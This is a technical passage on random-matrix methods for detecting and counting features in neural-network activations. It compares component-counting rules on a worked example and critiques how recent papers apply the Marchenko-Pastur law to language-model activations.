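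Some researchers concluded that detection below the threshold was impossible. Onatski and colleagues considered this too pessimistic. The eigenvalues as a whole still carry a little information, because the feature slightly shifts the bulk away from the Marchenko-Pastur law. They calculated the highest power that any test based on the eigenvalues can reach, where power is the probability of an alarm when the feature is present. For a single feature with excess variance h, normal data and a known noise variance, it is

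1 − Φ(z − √(−½ ln(1 − h²/γ)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If a layer contained only the fourth feature, with h = 0.4 and γ = 0.25, the best possible power would be about 18%. If the noise variance were unknown, the corresponding limit would be 11%. An older test by John, based on how far the eigenvalues deviate from their average, reaches about 9%.

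The best power approaches 100% only when h is very close to the threshold. At h = 0.49, when the threshold is 0.5, it is still about 35%. Making the layer and the sample larger in the same proportion doesn't help, because the formula depends only on h and γ.

Even a successful test of this kind would be of little use for counting features, because it shows only that the variance is not uniform, without giving a direction or a number. In a real layer, slightly uneven noise could shift the bulk as much as a weak feature would. According to Onatski and colleagues, Nadakuditi and Edelman call the number of population eigenvalues above the threshold the "effective number of identifiable signals". In the running example that number is three, although the layer has four features.

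A test could also use the recorded activations, not just their eigenvalues. Whether this helps depends on what the researcher knows about the feature's direction. If it could be any direction, Onatski and colleagues' results imply that no test can reduce both false alarms and misses to zero when the feature's strength is below the threshold. Perry and colleagues proved the same for directions whose entries have equal size and random signs.

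Some directions are sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. Perry and colleagues showed that if a direction is sparse enough, an exhaustive search over all possible directions can succeed where the largest eigenvalue fails. However, this search takes too much computation to be practical. In one of their plots, 3% of the entries are nonzero, which in a layer of 1,000 neurons would mean 30 neurons, and there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose them. For any fixed degree of sparsity, the advantage also disappears when the feature is strong enough, which corresponds to having relatively few samples. *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* assumes instead that the direction comes from a generative network, and finds no such gap between what is possible and what can be computed efficiently.

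The search is trivial in the most extreme sparse case, where the fourth feature lies along a single neuron. With 4,000 inputs, the sample variance of a pure-noise neuron has a standard error of about 0.022, and the largest of 1,000 such variances would be around 1.07. The feature's neuron would have a variance of about 1.4, so it would stand out in a list of the neurons' variances even though the feature doesn't show as a separate eigenvalue.

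The same calculation applies to any direction the researcher has chosen in advance, for example by comparing inputs that have some property with inputs that lack it. The variance along that direction would be about 18 standard errors above the noise level. The researcher has to choose the direction using other data, because a direction picked for its high variance in the same sample would show high variance even in pure noise. The threshold therefore applies to finding an unknown direction, and a feature below it can still be easy to confirm once someone has a good guess at its direction.

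### What a gap does guarantee

If the population covariance has a large enough gap after its k-th eigenvalue, sampling error can only slightly change the space spanned by the first k eigenvectors. This is the content of the Davis-Kahan theorem. The original version involves a mixture of population and sample eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a version that needs only the population gap. In the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses, it reads

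sin Θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

Here C is the population covariance, λₖ is its k-th eigenvalue, and Ĉ is the sample covariance. The norm ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Ĉ − C. Θ is the largest principal angle between the two k-dimensional spaces, which is the angle between the worst-aligned direction in one space and the other space.

An example based on one by Yu and colleagues shows why the error must be smaller than half the gap. Let the population covariance have variances of 3 and 1 on its two axes, so the gap is 2. An error slightly larger than 1 can lower the first variance to just under 2 and raise the second to 2. The second axis then has the larger variance, so the leading eigenvector turns by 90°.

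The theorem needs no assumption about the noise, so its bound is loose. In the running example, the error ‖Ĉ − C‖ is about 1.8, by the same kind of calculation that gave the outlier formula. For the gap between 10 and 5, the theorem guarantees an angle of at most about 46°, while the spiked model gives 10°. For the gap between 2 and 1.4, the theorem's bound on the sine of the angle exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the angle. The spiked model gives 39° for the largest angle between the space spanned by the first three eigenvectors and the true space. The weakest of the three features determines this angle.

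A researcher can observe only the sample gap, but can use it to bound the population gap with Weyl's inequality, which Yu and colleagues use in their proof. By this inequality, no sample eigenvalue differs from its population counterpart by more than ‖Ĉ − C‖, so the population gap is at least the sample gap minus twice that error. In the example, the first sample gap of 4.97 implies a population gap of at least about 1.3. The drop of about 0.25 after the third eigenvalue is smaller than twice the error, so the bound does not establish a population gap there. Recognising the third outlier requires the more specific theory of uniform noise.

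The guarantee covers the space as a whole, not the individual eigenvectors inside it. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the theorem concerns subspaces to avoid the difficulties caused by equal eigenvalues. In the earlier three-dimensional example with eigenvalues of 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, suppose sampling error adds a covariance of 0.01 between the first two axes and changes nothing else. The plane of the two features does not move, but the eigenvectors within it turn by 45°, so each becomes an equal mixture of both features.

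Unequal eigenvalues reduce this mixing. For normally distributed data, the formulas of Johnstone and Yang imply that with 4,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, features with variances of 10 and 5 typically mix by about 1°, while features with variances of 5 and 4.5 typically mix by about 9°. Both pairs have eigenvalues far above the bulk, so counting those eigenvalues would correctly give two features in each case, but the individual eigenvectors are much less reliable for the second pair.

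## Which rules for counting components work, and when does the gap itself suffice?

A counting rule uses the ordered list of sample eigenvalues to estimate the number of features. In the running example of four features in 1,000 dimensions, with 4,000 inputs and noise of variance 1, the three largest eigenvalues are about 10.28, 5.31 and 2.50. The rest lie in the bulk, whose upper edge is near 2.25. The fourth feature is below the detection threshold, so a rule that counts eigenvalues separated from the bulk can reliably find at most three features. Statisticians developed most of these rules for questionnaires, genetic data and stock returns, where they call features "components" or "factors".

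### A fixed cut and a look at the plot

Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps every eigenvalue above 1. Psychologists apply it to a correlation matrix, which is the covariance matrix after rescaling each variable to variance 1. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single variable does.

The rule makes sense for population eigenvalues but fails on samples, because sampling error pushes many noise eigenvalues above 1. Integrating the Marchenko-Pastur density from 1 to 2.25 gives 0.447, so the rule keeps about 447 of the 1,000 eigenvalues in pure noise of the running example's size. Adding the four features changes this number by at most four. In *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, Braeken and van Assen (2017) tried the rule on simulated noise with eight or more variables, and it kept more than two components every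 time. They note that the rule is still popular, partly because it is the default in widely used statistical software.

Cattell's scree test, from 1966, is the original method of looking for a gap. The researcher plots the eigenvalues in decreasing order and looks for the point where a steep slope becomes a flat tail. That point has no exact definition, so two people can read the same plot differently. In the running example, the first two drops are 4.97 and 2.81, the third is about 0.25, and later ones are mostly 0.02 or less. If the vertical axis runs up to 10, a drop of 0.25 takes up only a fortieth of the plot's height, so someone could easily decide that the tail starts at the third point and count two features.

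### Horn's parallel analysis

Horn proposed in 1965 to compare the data with simulated noise. The procedure, known as parallel analysis, has three steps.

1. Generate many matrices of independent random numbers, with the same n and d as the data.
2. Compute the ordered eigenvalues of each one, and record separately how the largest, the second-largest and so on vary between matrices.
3. Compare the first eigenvalue of the data with the simulated first eigenvalues, the second with the simulated second ones, and so on. Stop at the first one that is not large enough.

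Horn used the average of the simulated eigenvalues as the limit. Pure noise would exceed that limit in nearly half of samples, and most users now take the 95th percentile instead. Saccenti and Timmerman point out that, for the first eigenvalue, this is a simulated version of the Tracy-Widom test. The simulation needs many repetitions to be accurate, and they found that an estimated percentile could still be off by almost 1% with 100,000 random matrices.

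The later comparisons are harder to justify. In the running example, the fourth sample eigenvalue is the largest in the bulk and averages about 2.24. Parallel analysis compares it with the *fourth*-largest eigenvalue of pure noise, whose 95th percentile is only about 2.21. If the simulation uses the correct noise variance of 1, the fourth eigenvalue will therefore usually pass. The second-largest eigenvalue in the bulk is then compared with the fifth-largest of pure noise, and it may pass too.

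Saccenti and Timmerman measured the effect with normally distributed data containing up to three strong components, using the correct noise variance in the simulated matrices. With 300 samples of 300 variables and one strong component, the false-alarm rate for the second eigenvalue was as high as 50%, instead of the intended 5%. With three strong components, the rate for the fourth eigenvalue reached 100%. With 100 samples of 50 variables and three components with variances of 7, 6 and 5, parallel analysis kept 11.7 components on average.

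### Testing against the noise that remains

Johnstone's sequential version of the Tracy-Widom test avoids this mismatch. At step k, it treats the first k − 1 eigenvalues as real components and averages the rest to estimate the noise variance, as in the speech example. It then calculates the limit for the largest eigenvalue of pure noise in d − k + 1 dimensions. The test stops at the first eigenvalue below its limit.

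In the running example, the total variance is 1,014.4, so the first estimate of the noise variance is 1.0144 and the first 5% limit is 2.29. Removing the features from the average one at a time lowers the next three limits to 2.27, 2.26 and 2.25. The first three eigenvalues easily exceed their limits and the fourth usually does not, so the count is usually three.

In the simulation where parallel analysis kept 11.7 components, the sequential test kept 3.0. The test did less well when the variances were 3 and 2, keeping an average of 1.1 components. A variance of 2 is only slightly above the threshold, which is 1.71 for 100 samples of 50 variables.

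Saccenti and Timmerman also simulated questionnaire data with "major" factors, each strongly affecting five variables, and three times as many "minor" factors with small effects on all the variables. With ten major factors, 1,000 samples and the larger of two settings for the minor factors, parallel analysis gave 12.8 factors on average and the sequential test gave 16.2. With weaker minor factors, the averages were 10.0 and 12.4. Parallel analysis came closer to the number of major factors, but Saccenti and Timmerman argue that it can't distinguish major from minor factors and leaves out the minor ones only because it has less power to detect them. This seems right to me, since the reference eigenvalues don't depend on how many variables a factor affects.

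Both methods depend on the noise variance. In ratings of 14 emotions by 9,300 people in 48 countries, analyzed one country at a time, parallel analysis with a noise variance of 1 kept 9 to 14 of the 14 possible components. The variances of the ratings ranged from 1.17 to 9.45, so a noise variance of 1 was far too low. The sequential test, which estimates the noise variance from the data, kept two to four components.

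### How a strong feature hides weaker ones

In 1992 Buja and Eyuboglu replaced the random numbers in Horn's parallel analysis with shuffled data. They permuted the entries of each column independently, so each coordinate kept its values but lost its correlations with the others. With this version, the researcher doesn't need to assume that the noise is normally distributed or has the same variance in every coordinate.

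The disadvantage is that shuffling turns the features' variance into noise. Suppose the running example has a fifth feature with an excess variance of 500, spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates. It adds 0.5 to each coordinate's variance. After shuffling, the data look like noise of variance 1.5, and the edge of the bulk rises from 2.25 to about 3.37 (slightly more if we include the other four features). The outlier at 2.50 is now below that edge, so the method misses a feature it would otherwise have found. A fifth feature with an excess variance of about 100 would be enough to hide it.

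According to a rough rule in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017), shuffling hides a feature when its share of the summed strengths is below about 1/√n + 1/√d, where a feature's strength is the square root of its excess variance. Here that limit is 0.047. The second feature's share is 0.069 and the third's is 0.034, which is consistent with only the third being hidden. In simulations with 500 samples, 300 dimensions and two factors, errors began when the stronger factor had about 17 times the variance of the weaker one. Beyond about 34 times, the method consistently found only one factor.

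The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, permutation keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is clearly above the noise and none that is clearly below, with probability approaching 100% as the data grow. The proof requires independent noise in each coordinate and a dimension d that grows at least in proportion to n. The number of factors must stay fixed, and their variances must grow more slowly than √n. Each factor must also affect more than a few coordinates, though 6 out of 300 were enough in the simulations. If a feature lies along a single neuron, shuffling that neuron's activations leaves their variance unchanged, so the shuffled data have an equally large eigenvalue and permutation could miss even a very strong feature.

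### The Empirical Kaiser Criterion

Correlated factors cause a similar problem in questionnaires. Braeken and van Assen give an example with 200 respondents and 20 questions, five for each of four factors that correlate at 0.6 with one another. The factors account for 32% of each question's variance of 1, so the noise variance is 0.68. Shuffling treats all of the variance as noise, which makes the noise level about 1.5 times too high. Parallel analysis found one factor instead of four.

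Their alternative, the Empirical Kaiser Criterion, needs no simulation. It compares the j-th eigenvalue of the correlation matrix with

max( (1 + √γ)² × (d − λ₁ − … − λⱼ₋₁) / (d − j + 1), 1 )

where λ₁ to λⱼ₋₁ are the sample eigenvalues that it has already kept. The fraction is the average variance that remains, so each strong factor lowers the limit for the next. In the example with 20 questions, the first limit is 1.73 and the criterion finds all four factors.

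If the features in the running example are spread evenly over the neurons, the leading eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are about 10.13, 5.24, 2.46 and 2.21. The corresponding limits are 2.25, 2.23, 2.22 and 2.22, so the first three eigenvalues exceed their limits and the count is three. The fourth falls only slightly below its limit because the criterion uses the edge of the bulk without the Tracy-Widom allowance, and it would keep a fourth component in perhaps one sample in six.

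The criterion was tested on 2,500 simulated datasets for each combination of settings. The table shows how often each method found the right number of factors. The first two rows cover questionnaires of acceptable quality for which a formula predicted that the new criterion would succeed, so these rows favour it somewhat. The third row covers those for which the formula gave no guarantee.

| Factors | Combinations of settings | Empirical Kaiser Criterion | Parallel analysis |
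|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, success predicted | 144 | 98% | 99% |
| Correlated, success predicted | 407 | 95% | 83% |
| Correlated, no guarantee | 217 | 26% | 15% |

In 18 of the 407 combinations, parallel analysis never found the right number. Braeken and van Assen shuffled the data, which overestimated the noise and made counts too low. Saccenti and Timmerman instead supplied the correct noise variance, so only the mismatch in the ordering remained, and it made their counts too high. Which error dominates in a neural network would depend on how much of each neuron's variance comes from features.

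The formula has a minimum of 1 because a questionnaire scale needs an eigenvalue above 1 to be reliable. This reason does not apply to neurons, and removing the minimum raised the success rate for the 407 combinations from 95% to 97%.

### Deterministic parallel analysis

Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, replaced the shuffling with a calculation. If Φⱼ is the variance of coordinate j, the upper edge of the noise spectrum is the smallest value of

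1/w + γ × (average over j of Φⱼ/(1 − Φⱼw))

for w between 0 and 1/(largest Φⱼ). When all the variances equal σ², this reduces to the familiar σ²(1 + √γ)². The method keeps every eigenvalue above the edge. It gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster than 20 permutations in their tests.

In the running example with evenly spread features, every coordinate has variance 1.0144, so the edge is 2.28 and the count is three. The paper suggests that users could also require a component's singular value (the square root of its eigenvalue) to be 5% above the square root of the edge, to exclude components too weak to be worth interpreting. That would raise the eigenvalue cutoff to 2.52 and miss the third feature in most samples.

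The calculation uses the total variance of each coordinate, so strong features hide weak ones here too. An even spread across coordinates is the most favourable case, because unequal variances with the same average give a higher edge. Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation, which subtracts each accepted component from the data and then recalculates the edge. With the feature of excess variance 500, subtracting the first component lowers the edge from about 3.4 to 2.28, and the outlier at 2.50 becomes detectable again.

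Deflation can lower the edge too much. After it removes the three detectable features from the original running example, 997 directions remain, but the method still averages their variance over 1,000 coordinates. The edge falls to 2.242, close to the average value of the largest noise eigenvalue. By a rough calculation, the method would accept a fourth component, made up mostly of noise, in about a third of samples.

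On real data the error can be much larger. Dobriban and Owen analysed genetic data from 1,043 people in 51 populations, with 9,730 positions on chromosome 22 where people's DNA varies. Parallel analysis with permutations kept 212 components, and the deterministic version kept 122. With deflation, each subtraction lowered the edge enough to admit the next component, so the method kept all 1,042 possible components. A stricter variant, which keeps only components whose directions it can estimate well, kept four. That is probably too few, because plots of the first eight components showed clusters of people. Dobriban and Owen attribute deflation's failure to the nested structure of the populations, which violates the assumption that the samples are independent draws from one distribution.

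*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) concludes that the deterministic and deflated versions, and a variant that flips signs instead of permuting, are still sensitive to large signals.

### A threshold for reconstruction

The stricter variant uses a threshold that Perry (2009) and Gavish and Donoho (2014) derived to reconstruct the noise-free data as accurately as possible, not to count components. Keeping a component adds both signal and noise to the reconstruction, so keeping a real but weak component can make the reconstruction worse.

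For one feature, we can write the signal, after dividing the data by √n, as θabᵀ. Here θ² is the excess variance h, a is a unit vector with one entry per input, and b is the feature's direction. The data give an estimate σuvᵀ, where σ² is the sample eigenvalue. Leaving the component out gives a squared error of θ². Keeping it gives

σ² − 2σθ(a·u)(b·v) + θ²

so keeping it is better only if σ < 2θ(a·u)(b·v). Substituting the spiked-model formulas for σ and the two overlaps turns this into

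h² − (1 + γ)h − 3γ > 0

For γ = 0.25, the threshold keeps a feature only if its excess variance h is above 1.69, which corresponds to a sample eigenvalue of 3.09. It therefore keeps two features in the running example. The third has h = 1, and including it would double its squared error from 1 to 2. Keeping two is right for reconstruction but undercounts the features, even though the third is easy to detect.

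### The rules on one example

The table applies the rules to the running example, again with the features spread evenly over the neurons. The rules in the last three rows are based on drops or ratios, and the next part explains them.

| Rule | Cut | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 1 | about 450 |
| Parallel analysis with permutations | about 2.29 for the first eigenvalue, falling to 2.24 for the fourth | 3, sometimes more |
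| Sequential Tracy-Widom test | 2.29, falling to 2.25 | 3 |
| Empirical Kaiser Criterion | 2.25, falling to 2.22 (correlation matrix) | 3, sometimes 4 |
| Deterministic parallel analysis | 2.28 | 3 |
| The same with deflation | 2.28, falling to 2.24 | 3, often 4 |
| Gavish and Donoho | 3.09 | 2 |
| Largest drop | none | 1 |
| Largest ratio of neighbours | none | 2 |
| Last drop above a small cut | a drop of about 0.05 | 3 |

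No rule reliably finds the fourth feature. When a rule gives four, noise could have produced the extra component. The rules that give three all compare the eigenvalues, or the drops between them, with what noise would produce. The sequential Tracy-Widom test seems the best choice when the noise is uniform, because it controls false alarms at every step and strong features can mask weak ones only in the early steps.

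### Rules based on drops and ratios

A rule is consistent if the probability of a correct count approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. Whether a drop-based rule is consistent depends on how the features' variances grow with the amount of data.

Econometricians usually assume that the factors' eigenvalues grow in proportion to d, the number of variables. If a market-wide factor affects most stocks, adding more stocks adds more variance along that factor, while the largest noise eigenvalue stays bounded. Dobriban remarks that identifying the important factors is then trivial, but that factors in biology and the behavioural sciences are often much weaker.

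Ahn and Horenstein (2013) choose the k that maximises the ratio λₖ/λₖ₊₁, up to some maximum k. Their proof assumes a fixed number of factors whose variances all grow in proportion to d. As d grows, the ratios between factor eigenvalues and the ratios between noise eigenvalues settle at constants. The ratio of the last factor eigenvalue to the first noise eigenvalue grows without limit, so the ratio at the true k must eventually be the largest.

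It can take a long time. Suppose the excess variances of the four features grow in proportion to d, with n = 4d throughout.

| d | Outliers | Ratios, ending with the last outlier to the edge | Largest ratio gives | Largest drop gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.3, 5.3, 2.5 | 1.9, 2.1, 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 91, 41, 11.3, 5.3 | 2.2, 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 901, 401, 101, 41 | 2.2, 4.0, 2.5, 18 | 4 | 1 |

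The ratio rule becomes correct at about 18,000 dimensions, but the largest-drop rule never does, because the drops between features grow as fast as the drop from the last feature to the noise.

Onatski's (2010) estimator finds the last drop, up to a chosen maximum k, that is at least as large as a cut δ. Earlier drops can be any size. The proof assumes that the weakest factor's eigenvalue grows without limit, though it can grow more slowly than d. It also assumes that the top noise eigenvalues crowd together at the edge of the bulk, so that the drops between them shrink to zero. Onatski sets δ from the spacing of eigenvalues that are probably noise. In the running example, δ is roughly 0.05, which lies between the typical first drop within the noise (0.018) and the drop after the third feature (0.25). The estimator therefore gives three, even though these features are much weaker than the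 proof assumes.

Passemier and Yao's rule, which stops when successive drops become small, is the only one of the three designed for features of fixed variance. It is consistent if all the features are above the detection threshold and the cut shrinks to zero more slowly than n^(−2/3), the scale of the drops within the noise. Features of equal variance are hard to count because their sample eigenvalues can be close together by chance. If the running example had only two features, both of variance 5, the drop between their sample eigenvalues would be below 0.05 in about one sample in twenty. In those samples, a rule that stopped at the first small drop would count no features, because this drop is the first in the list. Passemier and Yao's later version requires two small drops in a row to stop.

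None of the rules can count a feature below the detection threshold. Very unequal feature strengths make the largest-drop and largest-ratio rules miscount, but have little effect on rules that compare each drop with a cutoff.

It is also unclear what growth in proportion to d would mean for a trained network, whose layers have a fixed width. Recording more inputs doesn't fix the simpler rules. With unlimited inputs, the sample eigenvalues approach the population values of 10, 5, 2, 1.4 and then 1. The largest drop still comes after the first eigenvalue and the largest ratio after the second, although all four features are now clearly above the noise.

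### The gap in spectral clustering

Spectral clustering, which groups data points using the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix, has its own version of the gap rule. It uses the Laplacian L = D − W, where W is the matrix of similarities between inputs and D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. If the inputs form k groups with no similarity between groups, and each group is connected, L has exactly k zero eigenvalues. With a little similarity between groups, k − 1 of them become slightly positive. The heuristic is therefore to list the eigenvalues in increasing order and look for the first large jump.

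For two groups of three inputs, with similarity 1 within groups and 0.1 between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.6 and four values of 3.3. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which correctly gives two groups. A second example has four groups of three inputs, arranged in two pairs. The similarity is 1 within a group, 0.5 between the groups in a pair, and 0.05 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.6, two values of 3.3 and eight of 4.8. The largest jump is still after the second, so the heuristic gives two, although there is a smaller jump after the fourth. Two and four are both valid counts because the data have structure at both levels, but the largest jump reveals only the coarser one.

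Theoretical guarantees for this heuristic come from models of random graphs with planted groups. If the number of groups and the connection probabilities stay fixed as the number of inputs N grows, the eigenvalues of the connection matrix that reflect the groups grow in proportion to N, while those due to noise grow only as √N. Econometricians make a similar assumption about strong factors. The gap between the group and noise eigenvalues is then guaranteed to grow, but it need not be the largest gap.

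### When the largest drop is enough

The largest drop gives the number of detectable features only if the drop from the weakest outlier to the bulk exceeds every drop between neighbouring outliers. This holds when the features have similar variances and are all well above the threshold. In the running example's setting, three features with variances of 10, 9.5 and 9 would give outliers at 10.28, 9.78 and 9.28. The drop to the bulk would be about 7, and every drop-based rule would count three features.

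Adding a fourth feature with variance 2 would produce an outlier at 2.50. The largest drop would still come after the third eigenvalue, and it would shrink only from 7.03 to 6.78. A dominant gap can therefore have any number of weaker features below it. To rule them out, a researcher has to know the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce and check that the next eigenvalue doesn't exceed it.

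## What noise baseline suits a trained network's activations?

The Marchenko-Pastur law applies to matrices whose entries are independent, with mean zero and equal variances, and activations have none of these properties. A trained network also gives the same activations each time it processes the same input, unless someone deliberately adds randomness, so there is no measurement noise to estimate from repeated recordings. "Noise" can only mean the variation that a researcher chooses not to count as features, and a baseline is a description of that variation.

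### How activations break the assumptions

The examples in this part have 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 samples, an average noise variance of 1 and, unless stated otherwise, no features. If all the entries were independent with equal variances, the bulk would end at 2.25.

Dependence between samples can distort the baseline most. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually record activations at many tokens of each document. Suppose the 4,000 samples are 1,000 distinct ones, each repeated four times. The repetition doesn't change the covariance, so the eigenvalues are the same as for the 1,000 distinct samples. The true γ is therefore 1 instead of 0.25, and the bulk ends at (1 + 1)² = 4 instead of 2.25. Under the Marchenko-Pastur density for γ = 1, about 14.4% of the eigenvalues lie between 2.25 and 4. A researcher who set the baseline at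 2.25 would count these noise eigenvalues, about 144 of the 1,000, as features.

Neighbouring tokens are similar rather than identical, but milder dependence also moves the edge of the eigenvalue bulk. If the correlation between samples is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further step, the bulk ends at about 2.89.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this dependence in five language models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters. They took the average inner product between the activations at two positions in a text, scaled so that a position's inner product with itself averages 1. This average falls slowly as the positions move apart, and its sum over all distances rises with depth in the network. At long distances the average levels off above zero, because all the tokens of a document share a common component. Keeping only every tenth token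 therefore does not make the samples independent. Shuffling the recorded tokens does not help either, because the covariance does not depend on their order.

Part of the dependence comes from features that stay active over many tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured this part with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Within stretches of text where a persistent feature was active, removing that feature lowered the correlation by 3% to 13%. Removing every active feature lowered it by 44% to 68%. The remaining correlation could come from noise or from features that the autoencoders missed, so the correlation of the raw activations may overstate how dependent the noise is.

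Nonzero means are easier to deal with. A mean of only 0.1 in every coordinate has a squared length of 10 over 1,000 coordinates. Without centring, this produces an eigenvalue near 11.3, larger than that of the strongest feature in the running example. Subtracting one overall mean may not be enough. In the first layer of a GPT-style model, each activation vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so subtracting one mean leaves the differences between positions in the data. Subtracting the mean separately at each position removes the position vector.

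Unequal variances widen the bulk even when the samples are independent. If half the coordinates have variance 0.5 and the other half have variance 1.5, the average is still 1, but the formula behind deterministic parallel analysis gives an edge of 2.83.

| Noise | True edge of the bulk | Noise eigenvalues above 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal variances | 2.25 | almost none |
| Half the coordinates with variance 0.5, half with 1.5 | 2.83 | about 70 |
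| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring samples | 2.89 | about 60 |
| Every sample repeated four times | 4.00 | about 144 |

In many language models, a few coordinates also take values far larger than the rest, sometimes on only a few tokens. If one coordinate has the value 100 on four of the 4,000 inputs, its variance rises from 1 to about 11, and those four inputs alone produce an eigenvalue near 11.3. Very large coordinates can also hide features. A single coordinate with a variance of about 1,000 doubles the layer's average variance. If a researcher uses that average as the noise variance, the edge moves from 2.25 to 4.5, and the running example's third outlier, at 2.50, falls below it.

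A slowly decaying spectrum is the hardest problem because it has no flat floor to estimate. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, derive such a decay for the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. They assume that the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), as in Zipf's law for words, and that the vectors are nearly at right angles. The eigenvalues of the covariance then fall at the same rate. A small GPT-2 model they trained also showed a long, steady decay.

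To apply the detection threshold, Huang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue after the r-th as white noise with the same average variance. This approximation does not seem accurate enough for the threshold. With α = 1.5, r = 10, d = 768 (the width of their GPT-2) and a first eigenvalue of 1, the eigenvalues after the tenth average 0.00072, but the eleventh is 0.027, 38 times as large. With γ = 0.25, a threshold based on that average would class 95 eigenvalues as signal instead of ten. The proof relies on the fact that almost all the later eigenvalues approach zero as d grows, but their ratios to one another do not approach 1.

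### What the fits to activations measured

Several recent methods use the Marchenko-Pastur curve on activations anyway. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. At each new token, the detector takes the activations of the last few dozen tokens from several layers and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance. It passes their distance from the Marchenko-Pastur curve, along with other properties of the spectrum, to a small classifier trained on labelled examples. On seven models, the best version scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

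They argue that the law applies because layer normalisation centres the activations and the coordinates are only weakly correlated. But layer normalisation subtracts the average over one token's coordinates, whereas the law requires each coordinate to average zero over the tokens. A coordinate can have the same large value on every token while each token's coordinates still average zero. The samples are also consecutive tokens, which are especially likely to be similar. For 30 independent samples of noise with variance 1 in 4,096 dimensions, all 30 nonzero eigenvalues would lie between about 114 and 161, so even one direction shared by the tokens could put an eigenvalue clearly outside that range.

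Ettori and colleagues did not test whether the eigenvalues from any stretch of text were as close to the curve as those of independent noise would be. The detector could work even if none were, because distance from any fixed curve can help separate two kinds of text. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the eigenvalues under the curve are noise.

The paper also misstates the detection threshold. It requires a population eigenvalue above σ²(1 + √γ)², the edge of the bulk, but the correct threshold is σ²(1 + √γ). *EigenShield* (2025), which filters the activations of vision-language models to resist adversarial attacks, uses the same incorrect threshold and assumes independent samples with mean zero. In the running example, the incorrect threshold would be 2.25, so the third feature, with a variance of 2, would wrongly seem undetectable.

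A related method compresses networks by keeping only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the Marchenko-Pastur edge. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, reports that the method removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a language model, while average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%. The estimate of the noise variance starts from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues. Quantiles around the median gave the best trade-off between size and accuracy, and higher quantiles removed too much. The number of directions kept therefore depends on a setting that users tune for compression. The method retrains the network after each cut, so good final accuracy does not show that the discarded directions carried no features.

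Two studies of weight matrices use the Marchenko-Pastur edge more cautiously. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the edge as a rough diagnostic, not as proof that everything below it is noise. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shuffles the entries of a weight matrix and looks for eigenvalues that exceed the edge by more than Tracy-Widom fluctuations would explain. Shuffling all the entries makes them close to independent, so the Marchenko-Pastur law should fit the shuffled matrix well. The same shuffle would be a poor baseline for activations because it would also destroy their unequal variances and the dependence between tokens.

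### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline keeps some properties of the activations and removes others. An eigenvalue above it is evidence only of something that the baseline removed.

| Baseline | Hypothesis that it tests | What an eigenvalue above it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | all entries are independent with equal variances | features, unequal variances or dependent samples |
| Noise with a general covariance | samples are independent and have the specified covariance | features, dependent samples or a wrongly specified covariance |
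| Separate permutation of each coordinate | samples are independent, and so are the coordinates | features, correlated noise or dependent samples |
| Shuffled inputs | the order of the tokens makes no difference | a response to word order or context |
| Untrained network | training makes no difference | structure that training added or strengthened |

For noise with a general covariance, the formula from deterministic parallel analysis gives the upper edge, with the population eigenvalues of the noise in place of the coordinate variances. But the noise covariance is hard to find. An unrestricted estimate from the same activations will include the features, so nothing will exceed the baseline. A researcher can instead estimate it from inputs that lack the properties of interest, but this works only for properties the researcher already has in mind.

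Separate permutation, the basis of one version of parallel analysis, needs no such model, but its result depends on the coordinates. It can miss even a strong feature that lies along a single neuron. Suppose such a feature has a total variance of 10. If we rotate the activations so that the feature spreads evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of 1.009 and the baseline ends near 2.27. The feature is now obvious, although the rotation has not changed the data's eigenvalues. If we instead use the data's eigenvectors as coordinates, permutation would barely change the largest eigenvalues, and the method would find almost nothing. If the weights that follow can undo a rotation, none of these sets of coordinates is more correct than another.

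Permutation also breaks the dependence between samples. If every sample is repeated four times, permuting each coordinate separately makes the rows almost independent, so the baseline's upper edge falls near 2.25 and the 144 false features are counted again. A better version moves all of a document's values for one coordinate as a block. The repeated samples then stay identical, and the upper edge is correctly at 4.

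A baseline made by running the trained network on shuffled text includes features that depend on a single word, because the network still represents the individual tokens. Subtracting this baseline therefore leaves those features out of the count. Shuffled text also differs from the text the network was trained on, so it could produce unusual activations.

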